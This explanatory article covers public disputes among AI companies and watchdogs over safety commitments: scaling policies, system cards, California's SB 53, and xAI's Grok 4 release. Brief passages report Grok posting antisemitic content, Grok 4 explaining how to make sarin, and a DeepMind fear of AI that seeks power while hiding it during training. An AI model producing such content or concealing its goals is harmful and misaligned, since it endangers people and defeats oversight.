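# Public criticism between AI organisations over safety commitments

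## Who criticises whom, and over which safety commitments

AI companies make public promises about how they will keep their most capable systems from causing a disaster. Critics publicly accuse them of breaking those promises or of never having taken the danger seriously. These critics include competing companies and their staff, people who have quit AI companies, and non-profit organisations that monitor the industry. Most of the disputes concern catastrophic risk, the risk that AI will cause mass deaths or comparable harm. This includes existential risk, the risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control.

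Five developers are involved in nearly all of these disputes. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, later started xAI, which makes Grok. Meta, the owner of Facebook, became known in AI for releasing models that anyone could download. People call these five frontier companies because they train models at or near the limit of what AI can currently do.

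The non-profits are more varied. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley has argued for many years that AI far more capable than people would probably be fatal to humanity. Encode and the Secure AI Project work on legislation, and an analysis for the California State Assembly lists both among the sponsors of the state's frontier AI law. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) does similar work in Washington. The Future of Life Institute publishes grades for the companies' safety practices.

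### Promises, and which of them bind

A safety commitment is a public promise by an AI developer about how it will test, restrict, disclose or delay its models. The most elaborate kind is the frontier safety framework, a written policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), first published in 2023. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the reasoning at a summit in Britain that November (*Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). He said that the computation behind AI was growing eightfold a year, which made general improvement predictable, but that nobody could easily predict when a particular ability would arrive. The policy is therefore conditional, requiring certain precautions if tests find a certain ability.

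A system card is a report, released with a model, that describes the model's safety tests and their results. The card OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023 described, among other things, how outside experts had tried to get dangerous advice from the model. The promise is to publish a card with each new model, and critics can see on the day of release whether the company has done so.

Companies also make promises to governments, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. The twenty companies that have signed agreed to write and publish a safety framework, and to assess and reduce the risks of their models. They face no penalty for failing to do so. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts the commitments among the lightest of the nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes it compares.

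For years, only reputation held American companies to these promises. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, changed that for the largest. It applies in full to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework and comply with it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk (defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident). A system card containing the required information satisfies this duty. Developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless they made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Brookings notes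 that the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million.

The company still writes the promise. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, among them capability thresholds, outside assessment and the security of the model's files, but leaves the thresholds themselves to the developer. The developer may also rewrite its framework, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. So a company that finds a commitment inconvenient has a lawful alternative to breaking it, which is to change it. (Anthropic's rewriting of its RSP in February 2026 is the best-known dispute over a change of this kind.)

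Enforcement of California's SB 53 depends heavily on critics. ARI objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to check compliance, so violations will come to light through press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found that California still did not require developers to undergo audits or models to meet a safety standard before release. Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, requires an independent audit of a developer's safety practices, which no other American jurisdiction does, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. New York's law is closer to California's, and the European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of the three state laws. The Seoul commitments remain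 voluntary, as do the agreements under which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let a US government centre test models before release. CSIS does not list Meta among these companies.

### Who is speaking

The weight of an accusation depends on what the accuser stands to gain from it and what the accuser was in a position to see. Leaders of competing companies have the most to gain. In February 2026 Anthropic bought Super Bowl advertisements with headlines such as "Betrayal", mocking OpenAI's plan to show advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called them "clearly dishonest" and added that Anthropic sells an expensive product to rich people. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI vs. Anthropic Super Bowl ad clash*, described this as a change of tone, since the two companies had mostly avoided naming each other before. The quarrel had nothing to do with catastrophic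 risk, but Anthropic was marketing itself as trustworthy, as it had on its San Francisco billboards the year before ("AI that you can trust"), and a company that does this profits when people doubt its competitor's safety record.

A rival critic is anyone who works for, owns or leads a company that competes with the one criticised. This includes ordinary employees who speak for themselves, though their case is a little different because nobody has approved their words, and an engineer or researcher may care more about the subject than about market share. It can be hard to separate an employee's personal view from the company's. During the same Super Bowl, Daniel Steigman, who works on OpenAI's coding product, wrote that he much preferred his employer's positive outlook on AI to Anthropic's negative one. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, reposted the remark with a supportive comment, which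 made it difficult to treat it as just one employee's opinion.

Independent critics have no commercial stake in a competing company. Most non-profit watchdogs and academics fit this description, but people move between these groups and the AI companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, lists where its contributors now work. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, co-founded the Future of Life Institute. These ties don't discredit the work, but they do mean that whether someone counts as independent can change over time.

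Former employees may know things that outsiders can't, but they may also hold a grudge. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026. On the day of the company's stock market debut, he addressed a protest outside its San Francisco headquarters calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems with less and less human work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler's inside knowledge is of OpenAI, so on Anthropic he is closer to an independent critic. He co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies.

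### Wrong beliefs and broken promises

Adler's remark is a judgement about how dangerous Anthropic's work is, not a claim that the company broke a promise. Someone who disagrees has to argue about how fast AI will improve, how well anyone can control it, and whether a careful company at the frontier makes matters better or worse. Criticism of what a company believes about catastrophic risk is usually like this, and such disputes can run for years without either side having to concede. The charge that a company broke a promise is narrower. If a company undertook to publish a system card with each model, anybody can check whether it released a model without one.

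A broken promise is easier to prove than a mistaken belief, which tempts critics who object to a company's beliefs to look for a promise it has broken. This approach can also miss what matters, because a company that promised little has few promises to break. Some criticism fits neither description. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman (2023) set out how OpenAI meant to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI generally smarter than humans). *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compared the company to an oil firm that doesn't regret its past drilling but plans to behave very well at some unspecified later time. The post's complaint was that the time to keep these commitments would never come, though OpenAI had not broken them.

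SB 53 mostly gives legal weight to accusations that a developer broke a promise. It also addresses beliefs in one provision, which bars developers from misleading the public about catastrophic risk from their models, but a good-faith exception protects a company that is sincerely and reasonably mistaken.

### Two companies founded on distrust

Musk traces OpenAI's origin to his objection to the beliefs of Google co-founder Larry Page. Testifying in April 2026 in his lawsuit against the company, he said it began with Page calling him a "specieist" for putting human beings ahead of machines (Fortune, 2026). Musk was the plaintiff and was recalling a conversation from more than a decade earlier, so his testimony alone is weak evidence.

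A document from the time is better evidence, because Altman wrote it before there was a company to defend. In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he preferred that "someone other than Google" get there first. He did not explain what was wrong with Google. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under some kind of non-profit, so that the technology would belong to the world. The email became public through the lawsuit. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* combines the court's material with emails that OpenAI chose to publish in 2024, so both parties to a bitter case influenced what outsiders can read.

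Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Several former employees told Nolan that the group left mainly because it felt OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Some added that Altman and Dario Amodei did not get on. Anthropic came to call its strategy a "race to the top", meaning that it sets a high safety standard and so pushes competitors to match it. The strategy implicitly criticises competitors, even when nobody at Anthropic names one.

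In December 2022, MIRI staff challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish plans for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend. OpenAI had recently published its approach, which relied on AI systems that were not themselves reliably aligned to help align later ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI thought this approach was wrong but praised OpenAI for having a plan and stating it. In *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers*, their colleague Rob Bensinger passed on their request that Anthropic and DeepMind each settle on a plan, with branches where it was uncertain, and announce it as the organisation's own, keeping the sensitive parts vague if necessary. The argument was that writing a plan forces a company to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where others can find the inconsistencies. Yudkowsky's impression was that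 neither company had a plan. Soares guessed that individuals had pieces of plans on which the organisation had never agreed.

The complaint was about a promise that nobody had made yet, but readers argued about whether Bensinger should have shown the two companies a draft first. Bensinger had not, and admitted that the information might therefore be wrong. One commenter thought sharing a draft would have been more polite and better tactics. Another said that MIRI's people were paid for this work and widely respected, so they should at least have emailed the companies. The opposing view was that routinely clearing criticism with its targets doubles or triples the effort of publishing, and had already kept important things from being said. Bensinger agreed with that view, offered to add any replies from the companies to the post, and said readers should mark MIRI down if it had guessed wrong.

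### Did the criticism work?

Companies revise their policies all the time and for many reasons, so a change that follows a complaint may owe nothing to it. Four questions help to sort the cases:

1. What changed?
2. Did it change after the criticism, or was it already under way?
3. What reason did the company give?
4. What else could explain the change?

It is hard to tell whether criticism led a company to act. A company seldom gains by admitting that it acted because of a critic, so its silence is little evidence that the criticism had no effect. Open acknowledgement is stronger evidence of influence, although a company can also thank its critics for a step it had already planned.

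On 7 March 2023, about three months after MIRI's challenge, members of DeepMind's alignment team put slides about their strategy online. The slides described the team's main fear, an AI system that seeks power and hides this during training, and its ways of preventing or detecting such a system. They also compared the team's approach with OpenAI's. The team warned that DeepMind had not officially endorsed the slides and that they were not a complete plan, which is close to what Soares had guessed. The next day Anthropic published *Core views on AI safety* (2023), a statement by the organisation itself. It set out what Anthropic would do in optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios, defined by how hard safety turns out to be. Anthropic called its plans "short-term bets" to which it had little attachment. On LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, a reader commenting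 on Anthropic's statement linked to all three companies' documents, so the public could by then compare them roughly as MIRI had wanted.

Anthropic and DeepMind both published after the challenge, but part of DeepMind's publication was older. Krakovna had published its division of alignment work into "components" and "enablers" in June 2022. Anthropic said it felt timely to explain its views because more people had become aware of AI progress.

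That reason is believable, because ChatGPT had appeared at the end of November 2022, almost exactly when MIRI posted its challenge. *Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT 'breaks capitalism'* (Bove, 2023) reported that it reached a million users in as little as five days. Every AI company now had a large audience wanting to know what it was doing. We therefore can't tell from the dates whether the public attention or MIRI's challenge prompted the documents. OpenAI's behaviour slightly favours public attention, because MIRI had praised OpenAI and asked it for nothing, yet it published *Planning for AGI and beyond* on 24 February, within two weeks of the others. On the other side, people on the forums had complained that Anthropic engaged with such questions less than its competitors did, and Anthropic's staff replied to readers there once the statement was out, so the company clearly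 cared what that audience thought. MIRI may have hastened the two documents or influenced their content, but there is no good evidence that they would not have appeared without it.

Anthropic said in its statement that it would soon commit to developing models beyond a certain capability level only if it could meet safety standards, and that it would let an outside organisation evaluate the models. MIRI had not asked for this, but it was the most consequential part of the statement. The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) followed later that year.

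## Why organisations criticise in public, and when it pays

MIRI posted its challenge to Anthropic and DeepMind publicly when it could have emailed them. A public post also reaches people the companies depend on, so a company that rejects the argument may still act because it worries about what those people will do.

### Who can make a company act

Customers are the most obvious of these people, but they seldom do much. Brayden King, a management professor at Northwestern University, found that people who believed they had joined a boycott bought no differently from people who didn't support it, he says in Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* Boycotts can still succeed. King studied 133 that began between 1990 and 2005, and about a quarter won a concession, according to Northwestern's Kellogg School of Management. All 133 had attracted national newspaper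 attention, so the success rate for campaigns in general is probably lower. The amount of media coverage predicted success better than the number of people who signed a petition or took part, the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research reported.

Companies can also gain customers from a public quarrel. Claude went to the top of Apple's download charts in the days after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demands in early 2026, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, summarising an Axios report. Some of the people who downloaded it may have admired the refusal, and others may have just heard of Claude for the first time.

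Investors read the news coverage too. King found that when a boycott lasted, the target's share price fell by an average of 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage. Anthropic had no publicly traded shares until November 2026, so before then critics could hope to worry only its private investors.

Staff may matter more in AI than in most industries, because a researcher who loses faith in one company can join a competitor or start one, as Anthropic's founders did. In a podcast interview in July 2025, Amodei said that anyone working for a leader who isn't sincere is "just contributing to something bad". Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, noted that Amodei was explaining why he left OpenAI and did not mention Altman directly. OpenAI's researchers could still take the remark as a reason to leave. But it is hard to measure how much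 criticism affects recruitment, because outsiders rarely learn why somebody turned down a job.

Regulators are the only people on this list who can compel a company to act. They also rely on critics for information, as California does in enforcing SB 53.

Criticism of one company can change what its competitors do. Once one developer has published a safety framework, critics can ask the others why they have none. Companies that nobody has criticised yet may also improve their practices to avoid being next. Amer and Bonardi, who study how companies respond to activists, suggest that such anticipation might matter more than how companies react once criticised.

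### The race to the top

Anthropic's strategy depends on competitors copying its safety precautions. Amodei contrasts this race to the top with a race to the bottom, in which companies release products as fast as they can regardless of the risks. Suppose a leading company adopts a costly precaution and still sells its product. Its competitors then lose more by refusing the precaution than by copying it, because they can no longer say it is impractical, and their customers, staff and regulators can compare them with the leader.

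Amodei's main example is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that Anthropic was the first to publish such a policy and that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months. He acknowledged that Anthropic sometimes follows them. The order of events fits his account, but the companies also had other reasons to write such policies, including a promise many of them made to governments at Seoul in 2024. In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach observes that OpenAI's and DeepMind's frameworks resemble Anthropic's, but that large laboratories under similar regulatory pressure might have written similar documents independently.

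Amodei's own description of the strategy reveals a drawback. In an October 2026 reply to a critic, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), he wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" when the company is at the frontier. Few competitors would copy a company whose models nobody used. But to stay at the frontier, Anthropic has to keep building more capable models, and each one gives its competitors a reason to hurry. Dubach adds that competitors become less willing to copy Anthropic's precautions as it takes more of their revenue and contracts.

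*Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer CA23, argues that Anthropic is in practice racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and plans to pause there and spend its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. The post treats the strategy as deeply flawed, but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. The disagreement is about whether better precautions across the industry justify faster AI development, and nobody has a good way to measure either.

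Amodei said in the CFR interview that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, partly because it did not want to start a race. ChatGPT started one anyway. Amodei's supporters can argue from this that restraint by one company achieves little, but his critics can also argue that Anthropic knew a release by a leading company speeds up the race.

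Competitors can also weaken a standard. In February 2026 Anthropic softened the central commitment of its RSP, acknowledging that one company's pledges would not survive while rivals had no such constraints, according to Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026). Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, blamed the companies. He told Axios, in remarks that Atlas Daily relayed, that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. A law binds every company at once, so none has to accept constraints before its rivals do.

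### What refusing costs, and what giving in costs

Tyler Johnston ran campaigns against food companies for The Humane League, an animal-welfare group, before turning to AI. In *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* and related forum comments, he suggested that a company gives in when it expects resisting the campaign to cost at least as much as taking the specific action campaigners demand. He warned that this rule was speculation from experience and an oversimplification, since companies are full of people who sometimes just want to do the right thing.

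Some invented numbers illustrate the rule. Suppose critics want a company to make a safety commitment that would mean a loss of 10 for the company. If it refuses, the pressure campaign will cause a loss of 30 through bad publicity, unhappy staff and trouble with regulators. If it commits and the critics mostly leave it alone, further pressure will cause a loss of 5. If it commits and they press on almost as hard, further pressure will cause a loss of 25.

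| What happens | Cost of the commitment | Cost of the pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company refuses | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| It commits and the critics ease off | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| It commits and the critics press on | 10 | 25 | 35 |

A company that expects critics to ease off once it commits will commit, because it would lose 15 in total by committing and 30 by refusing. A company that expects them to press on will refuse, because it would lose 35 by committing. The commitment itself accounts for 10 of the loss in both cases, so a company will commit only if it expects doing so to reduce the pressure by more than 10. Critics who are always furious therefore give a company little reason to commit, however much damage they can do.

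The cost of the commitment also matters, and Johnston worried that in AI it might have no upper limit. A food company that switches to cage-free eggs pays somewhat more for one ingredient and can calculate the cost in advance. An AI company that delays a model might lose its place in the market. Johnston pointed out that Google had more than 90 per cent of web search, yet Microsoft's new chatbot for Bing caused a "code-red" there. If a delay costs 200 in the units of the example, a campaign worth 30 won't bring it about. We should therefore expect public pressure to win commitments that cost little, such as publishing a missing system card, more often than expensive ones, such as postponing a model.

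### Partial progress and candour

Johnston's warning about AI campaigns concerns the bottom row of the table. When scaling policies were new, campaigners who thought them inadequate ran advertisements quoting AI leaders who had admitted that things could go catastrophically wrong. Johnston thought both the policies and the admissions were good, though not good enough. If critics use them against a company, he argued, it learns that it would have been better off publishing no policy and saying nothing about the danger. The public also then gets angry at the companies that discuss existential risk rather than at those that don't.

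Johnston had learned a different approach from animal-welfare groups. When the fried-chicken chain Popeyes promised better conditions for its chickens, Mercy For Animals publicly commended it. Johnston doubted that anyone at the group thought Popeyes was now blameless. He read the praise as a signal to Popeyes and its competitors that a company that moves ahead of the others will get some relief.

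Several readers disagreed with Johnston. One defended the advertisements, arguing that the public has a right to know when people think their own work might kill everyone, and would reasonably ask why they are doing it. In the campaigners' view, the companies were already behaving badly by building such systems at all, so there was no good behaviour to reward. Another reader doubted that AI leaders would ever go quiet, because others would then take over the public debate, and suggested that one group could attack while another praised. The suggestion relies on the radical flank effect, in which a movement's radicals change how much support its moderates get. Johnston replied that radicals may help moderates by making their own demands, but that this doesn't mean they help by attacking the reform the moderates are trying to win. The reader accepted the point and withdrew the comment.

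There is some evidence that companies say less in public when they are attacked. Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis of Brigham Young University examined 18 years of data on thousands of companies and the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, which recognises the top tenth of companies in each industry for sustainability. Companies that faced boycotts, protests or similar threats became less likely to publicise their place in the index. The Alliance for Research on Corporate Sustainability's *Green hush* gives the example of the chipmaker Advanced Micro Devices, which had advertised its membership for several years, then said nothing about it for two years after an environmental group sued it in 2006. The parallel with AI is imperfect, because these companies stopped publicising an award, while Johnston feared that AI leaders would stop admitting a danger. But in both cases the company says less because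 critics can use its words against it.

The best argument against Johnston's advice is that it rewards safety-washing, or presenting a company or product as safer than its conduct warrants. If critics ease off whenever a company promises something, it will look for the promise that demands the least of it. Johnston saw this danger himself, writing that food companies happily say they are "committed to animal welfare" but resist naming a standard that somebody could hold them to. Companies under attack also tend to change the subject. Mary-Hunter McDonnell, who has studied boycotts with King, examined 221 companies that had been boycotted for reasons other than giving too little to charity. She found that they increased their statements about their good works by as much as 12 per cent, according to Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving*.

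To answer this objection with the same invented numbers, suppose the company could also make a vague promise that costs it only 1. If critics reduce their pressure to 5 after any promise, the vague one costs the company 6 in total and the real one 15, so it will choose the vague one. But if they keep the pressure at 20 after a vague promise and reduce it to 5 only after a real one, the totals are 21 and 15, and the real commitment has the lowest total of all the company's options. Critics can therefore follow Johnston's advice without rewarding vague promises, provided they can tell which commitments are real and agree on them.

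This was difficult in AI because critics often could not say exactly what they wanted. For example, a company could hardly promise an outside audit before anyone had decided who would do it and what it would cover. Johnston suggested borrowing a method from campaigns over chicken breeds. The campaigners didn't yet know which breeds suffered least, so they got companies to promise to use whichever breeds a named certifier later approved. An AI company could similarly promise to run, and report, whatever tests a trusted body later recommended.

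### Why well-regarded companies attract critics

In *Good Firms, Good Targets*, King and McDonnell (2015) tested whether a good name and good works shield a company when something goes wrong (the "halo hypothesis") or make activists more likely to target it (the "liability hypothesis"). They used data on boycotts in the United States from 1990 to 2005. They measured a company's social responsibility by its announcements on the subject in the six months before a boycott, and measured its general reputation separately.

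The results supported the liability hypothesis on both measures. Companies that announced more good works were more likely to face a boycott, and so were companies with better reputations. King and McDonnell offered two explanations. A company that calls itself responsible creates expectations, so any lapse is more noticeable and does more harm to its image. Activists also want attention for their cause, and targeting a famous company brings it.

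Sharon Gilad, who reviewed the work for Jotwell, a journal of legal scholarship, was not surprised by the finding on reputation, because a company's reputation mostly reflects its commercial success and activists are known to prefer prominent targets. She found the result on good works more troubling, but cautioned that announcing good works isn't the same as behaving well. If the companies that talk most about responsibility behave no better than others, activists may be reacting to empty claims, and the result would not show that good behaviour attracts attacks.

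Other researchers describe the choice of target differently. *Target Selection by Activists and the Structure of Competition* presents a mathematical model in which activists choosing between companies in different industries tend to pick the one with the weaker reputation or the one more sensitive about its reputation. McDonnell, Soule and King (2017), in *Taking Aim*, argue that activists mostly target companies that have been either very receptive or very resistant to past demands, and test this on 300 large firms over fifteen years. These ideas are more compatible than they seem, because a company that sells itself on its conscience has a good name, is sensitive about it, and has usually given in before. Such a company is also more likely to respond. McDonnell found that boycotted companies with better reputations increased their charitable activity by as much as 30 per cent.

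Critics of AI companies therefore have good reason to focus on Anthropic even if they think a competitor is worse, because they are more likely to get an answer and newspaper coverage. This can still have a perverse result. Gilad noted that irresponsible companies face little pressure to improve, and an AI company that has promised nothing and cares little about its image may escape criticism.

### The reputation that companies share

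When a company criticises a competitor, it may also damage itself and companies that have nothing to do with the quarrel. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, explain this with the idea of a reputation commons, which Barnett and Andrew King (not the boycott researcher cited above) had developed earlier with Michael Lenox. A commons exists when the public can't judge each company separately, so what one company does affects how people judge the others. The companies then share a reputation as fishing boats share a stock of fish, and any of them can damage it for all.

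Barnett and King give examples from the stock market. When one pharmaceutical company recalled a drug, the shares of 50 competitors fell by 1 per cent. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. Regulators may also treat companies alike, because they cannot tell which ones are careful. The American government could not establish which firms had filled the country's toxic waste dumps, so it charged all chemical producers a fee towards the clean-up. Most people know even less about how AI companies differ in their safety testing, and someone who hears that one is reckless may conclude that they all are.

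Suppose one of four AI companies publicly accuses another of recklessness. The accuser takes business worth 12 from its rival, but the public also trusts the industry less, which costs each of the four companies 5. The accuser gains 7 overall, its rival loses 17, and the other two lose 5 each. The business only moves from one company to another, so the group's total loss is the 20 caused by reduced trust.

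Suppose one of four AI companies publicly accuses another over its safety commitments. The accuser gains 12 units and the target loses 12, but the accusation also reduces trust in the industry, so each of the four loses 5. The accuser still comes out 7 ahead because the other three bear 15 of the 20 units lost through reduced trust. Each of the others has the same temptation. If every company makes one such accusation and is the target of one, the gains and losses of 12 cancel out, but each suffers the loss of trust four times and ends up 20 worse off than if all had kept quiet. Industries sometimes respond by setting common rules for their members, as American chemical companies did.

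These sums include only the companies' interests. If the four don't deserve the public's trust, losing it may be good for everybody else, since it could lead to stricter laws. An accusation can also help people to tell companies apart. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies*, a study of European chlorine producers, argues that an industry's reputation increasingly depends on its weakest member, so careful companies have a reason to criticise a careless one openly. Saying "this company published no safety tests and the other three did" might not harm the other three, whereas saying "AI companies can't be trusted" harms all four.

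### When to believe a competitor

In the example, the accuser gains 12 in business whether or not the accusation is true, so its audience learns little from the fact that it made one. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised this kind of doubt about Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow AI development. Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. But Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf questioned whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

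Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, had made a harsher charge the year before. It accused Amodei of lobbying for regulatory capture, the shaping of regulation by companies to serve their own interests. Lichtenberg reported that Amodei called the claim that he wanted to control the industry an "outrageous lie". Nvidia sells chips to developers whom stricter rules might hold back, so its accusation deserves as much scepticism as Amodei's warnings.

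In the same interview Amodei asked for "more people willing to go against their interest", and criticism is more believable when the speaker stands to lose by it. If the accuser in the example also lost a contract worth 10 by speaking out, it would end up 3 worse off, and profit would no longer explain its decision. Anthropic's outspokenness has hurt the company. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) described it as increasingly isolated in nearly every major policy fight, and the Pentagon had blacklisted it. But the rush of downloads followed the same dispute with the Pentagon, so an organisation can win back part of what it gives up in public. Mowshowitz accepted that Anthropic had given up a lot for the safety measures Amodei listed in his October reply, but thought that other considerations had left it little choice in several cases.

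Critics also become more believable when they admit their own faults, because doing so gives up some of the advantage that a critic with purely commercial motives would want. Amodei conceded in that reply that some of his critic's examples were mistakes by Anthropic. Such concessions add the most credibility when they reveal something people didn't already know.

A critic's motive matters least when anyone can check the criticism, such as a claim that a system card is missing. Competitors may be unusually good at spotting such gaps, since they run similar tests and know what a thorough report contains. But their motive still affects where they look. An engineer who correctly reports that a competitor's system card is missing has not told the public whether their own employer's tests are any better.

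## OpenAI and Anthropic researchers on xAI's Grok 4, 2025

In July 2025 two safety researchers, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Boaz Barak of OpenAI, publicly criticised xAI for releasing its most capable model, Grok 4, without a system card. Both worked for competitors, but anyone could check their claim, and it was true. xAI published a card six weeks after the release. It is unclear how much the researchers' criticism influenced that decision, because xAI was also under several other kinds of pressure.

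### The release of Grok 4

On 8 July, Grok, which replies publicly to users on Musk's social network X, began praising Hitler, posting antisemitic remarks and calling itself "MechaHitler". Musk said the next day that Grok had been "too eager to please" and that xAI would fix the problem. He and his staff then presented Grok 4 in an hour-long demonstration without mentioning the posts, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4* (2025).

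An older version of Grok had written those posts, but Grok 4 soon had problems of its own. Users who asked for its surname sometimes got "MechaHitler", because it had no surname, searched the web for one and found the joke. When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI apologised for the older version's "horrific behavior", changed Grok 4's instructions and published the changes. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) relayed a reader's doubt that the instructions were to blame. The reader argued that other companies' models don't turn racist when somebody edits a few lines of their instructions, so xAI's training was probably looser to begin with.

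The offensive posts made people wonder what else xAI had failed to test for, even though such posts are not a catastrophic risk. xAI had published no safety results for Grok 4 or any earlier Grok.

### What Marks and Barak wanted

Marks posted first, on 13 July. He called the release "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major AI companies. He wanted to know which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether the results warranted extra safeguards.

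Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave at OpenAI, followed on 15 July, calling xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". He objected that there was no system card and no information about tests for dangerous capabilities. He also said that Grok gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods, which made it unclear whether xAI had done any safety training. He criticised Grok's new "companion" characters for encouraging emotional dependence. Neither man set a deadline or threatened anything, but both implied that xAI should publish what its competitors published.

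Barak wrote that he had not wanted to post because he worked at a competitor, "but it's not about competition", and that he appreciated xAI's scientists and engineers. He also named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers that did publish such reports. Crediting OpenAI's other competitors would be an unlikely way to win it customers, but this does not prove his motive.

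In *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal*, Al-Sibai reports that Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI also "have issues" with their safety reporting. But in Marks's view, they at least did something to assess a model before release and document the findings, whereas xAI did not. The concession made the comparison fairer, but it did not hurt Anthropic, since Google and OpenAI are also its competitors.

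Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and was then advising xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no tests for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. (The centre organised a campaign against Anthropic's safety reputation the following year.) If the reply was accurate, xAI had done some testing, contrary to what Marks said, but he was still right that it had documented nothing. The public could not tell how good the tests were, which was the original complaint.

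### Google and OpenAI had been late too

Nolan noted that critics had already attacked Google and OpenAI that year for releasing models before the accompanying reports. In the best-known case, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in late March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. Google had labelled the first release experimental and said the documentation would come with the full release. The label made little difference to safety, because the public could already use the model.

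Google's delay was arguably the clearer breach of a promise, although Google was three weeks late with one card and xAI had never published any. At the White House in July 2023, several leading companies, including Google and OpenAI, promised to publish reports on all major releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. xAI had not publicly joined them. It had signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024, which include being open about a model's capabilities and risk assessments, but these do not clearly require a card on the day of release. Marks was therefore careful to accuse xAI of departing from industry practice, not of breaking a promise.

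### The card and the policy of August 2025

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August. It answered much of what Marks had asked, and the answers were not trivial. xAI's greatest concern was Grok 4's knowledge of biology. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the model scored between 60 and 71 per cent, depending on the version, against 22 per cent for human experts. Because of this, xAI had added filters to block help with biological weapons, and similar ones for chemical weapons. So the results did call for extra safeguards, as Marks had suspected they might.

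Those safeguards seem to have been missing in July. In *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails*, an anonymous tester on LessWrong reported getting harmful answers without sophisticated tricks. The card reported that the model refused almost all harmful requests, but about a week after xAI published it, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, found that Grok 4 would still explain how to make the nerve agent sarin. Grok 4 stopped doing so shortly afterwards. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman (2025) suggested that xAI's test questions might have been unrealistic, for example by including only requests that openly stated harmful intent.

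xAI also deleted a paragraph from the card within two days, without announcing it or changing the date. Stein-Perlman preserved the text. It described tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which had found that Grok 4 without safeguards posed a plausible risk of helping a non-expert make a chemical or biological weapon, much as other leading models did. Stein-Perlman did not know why xAI had removed it.

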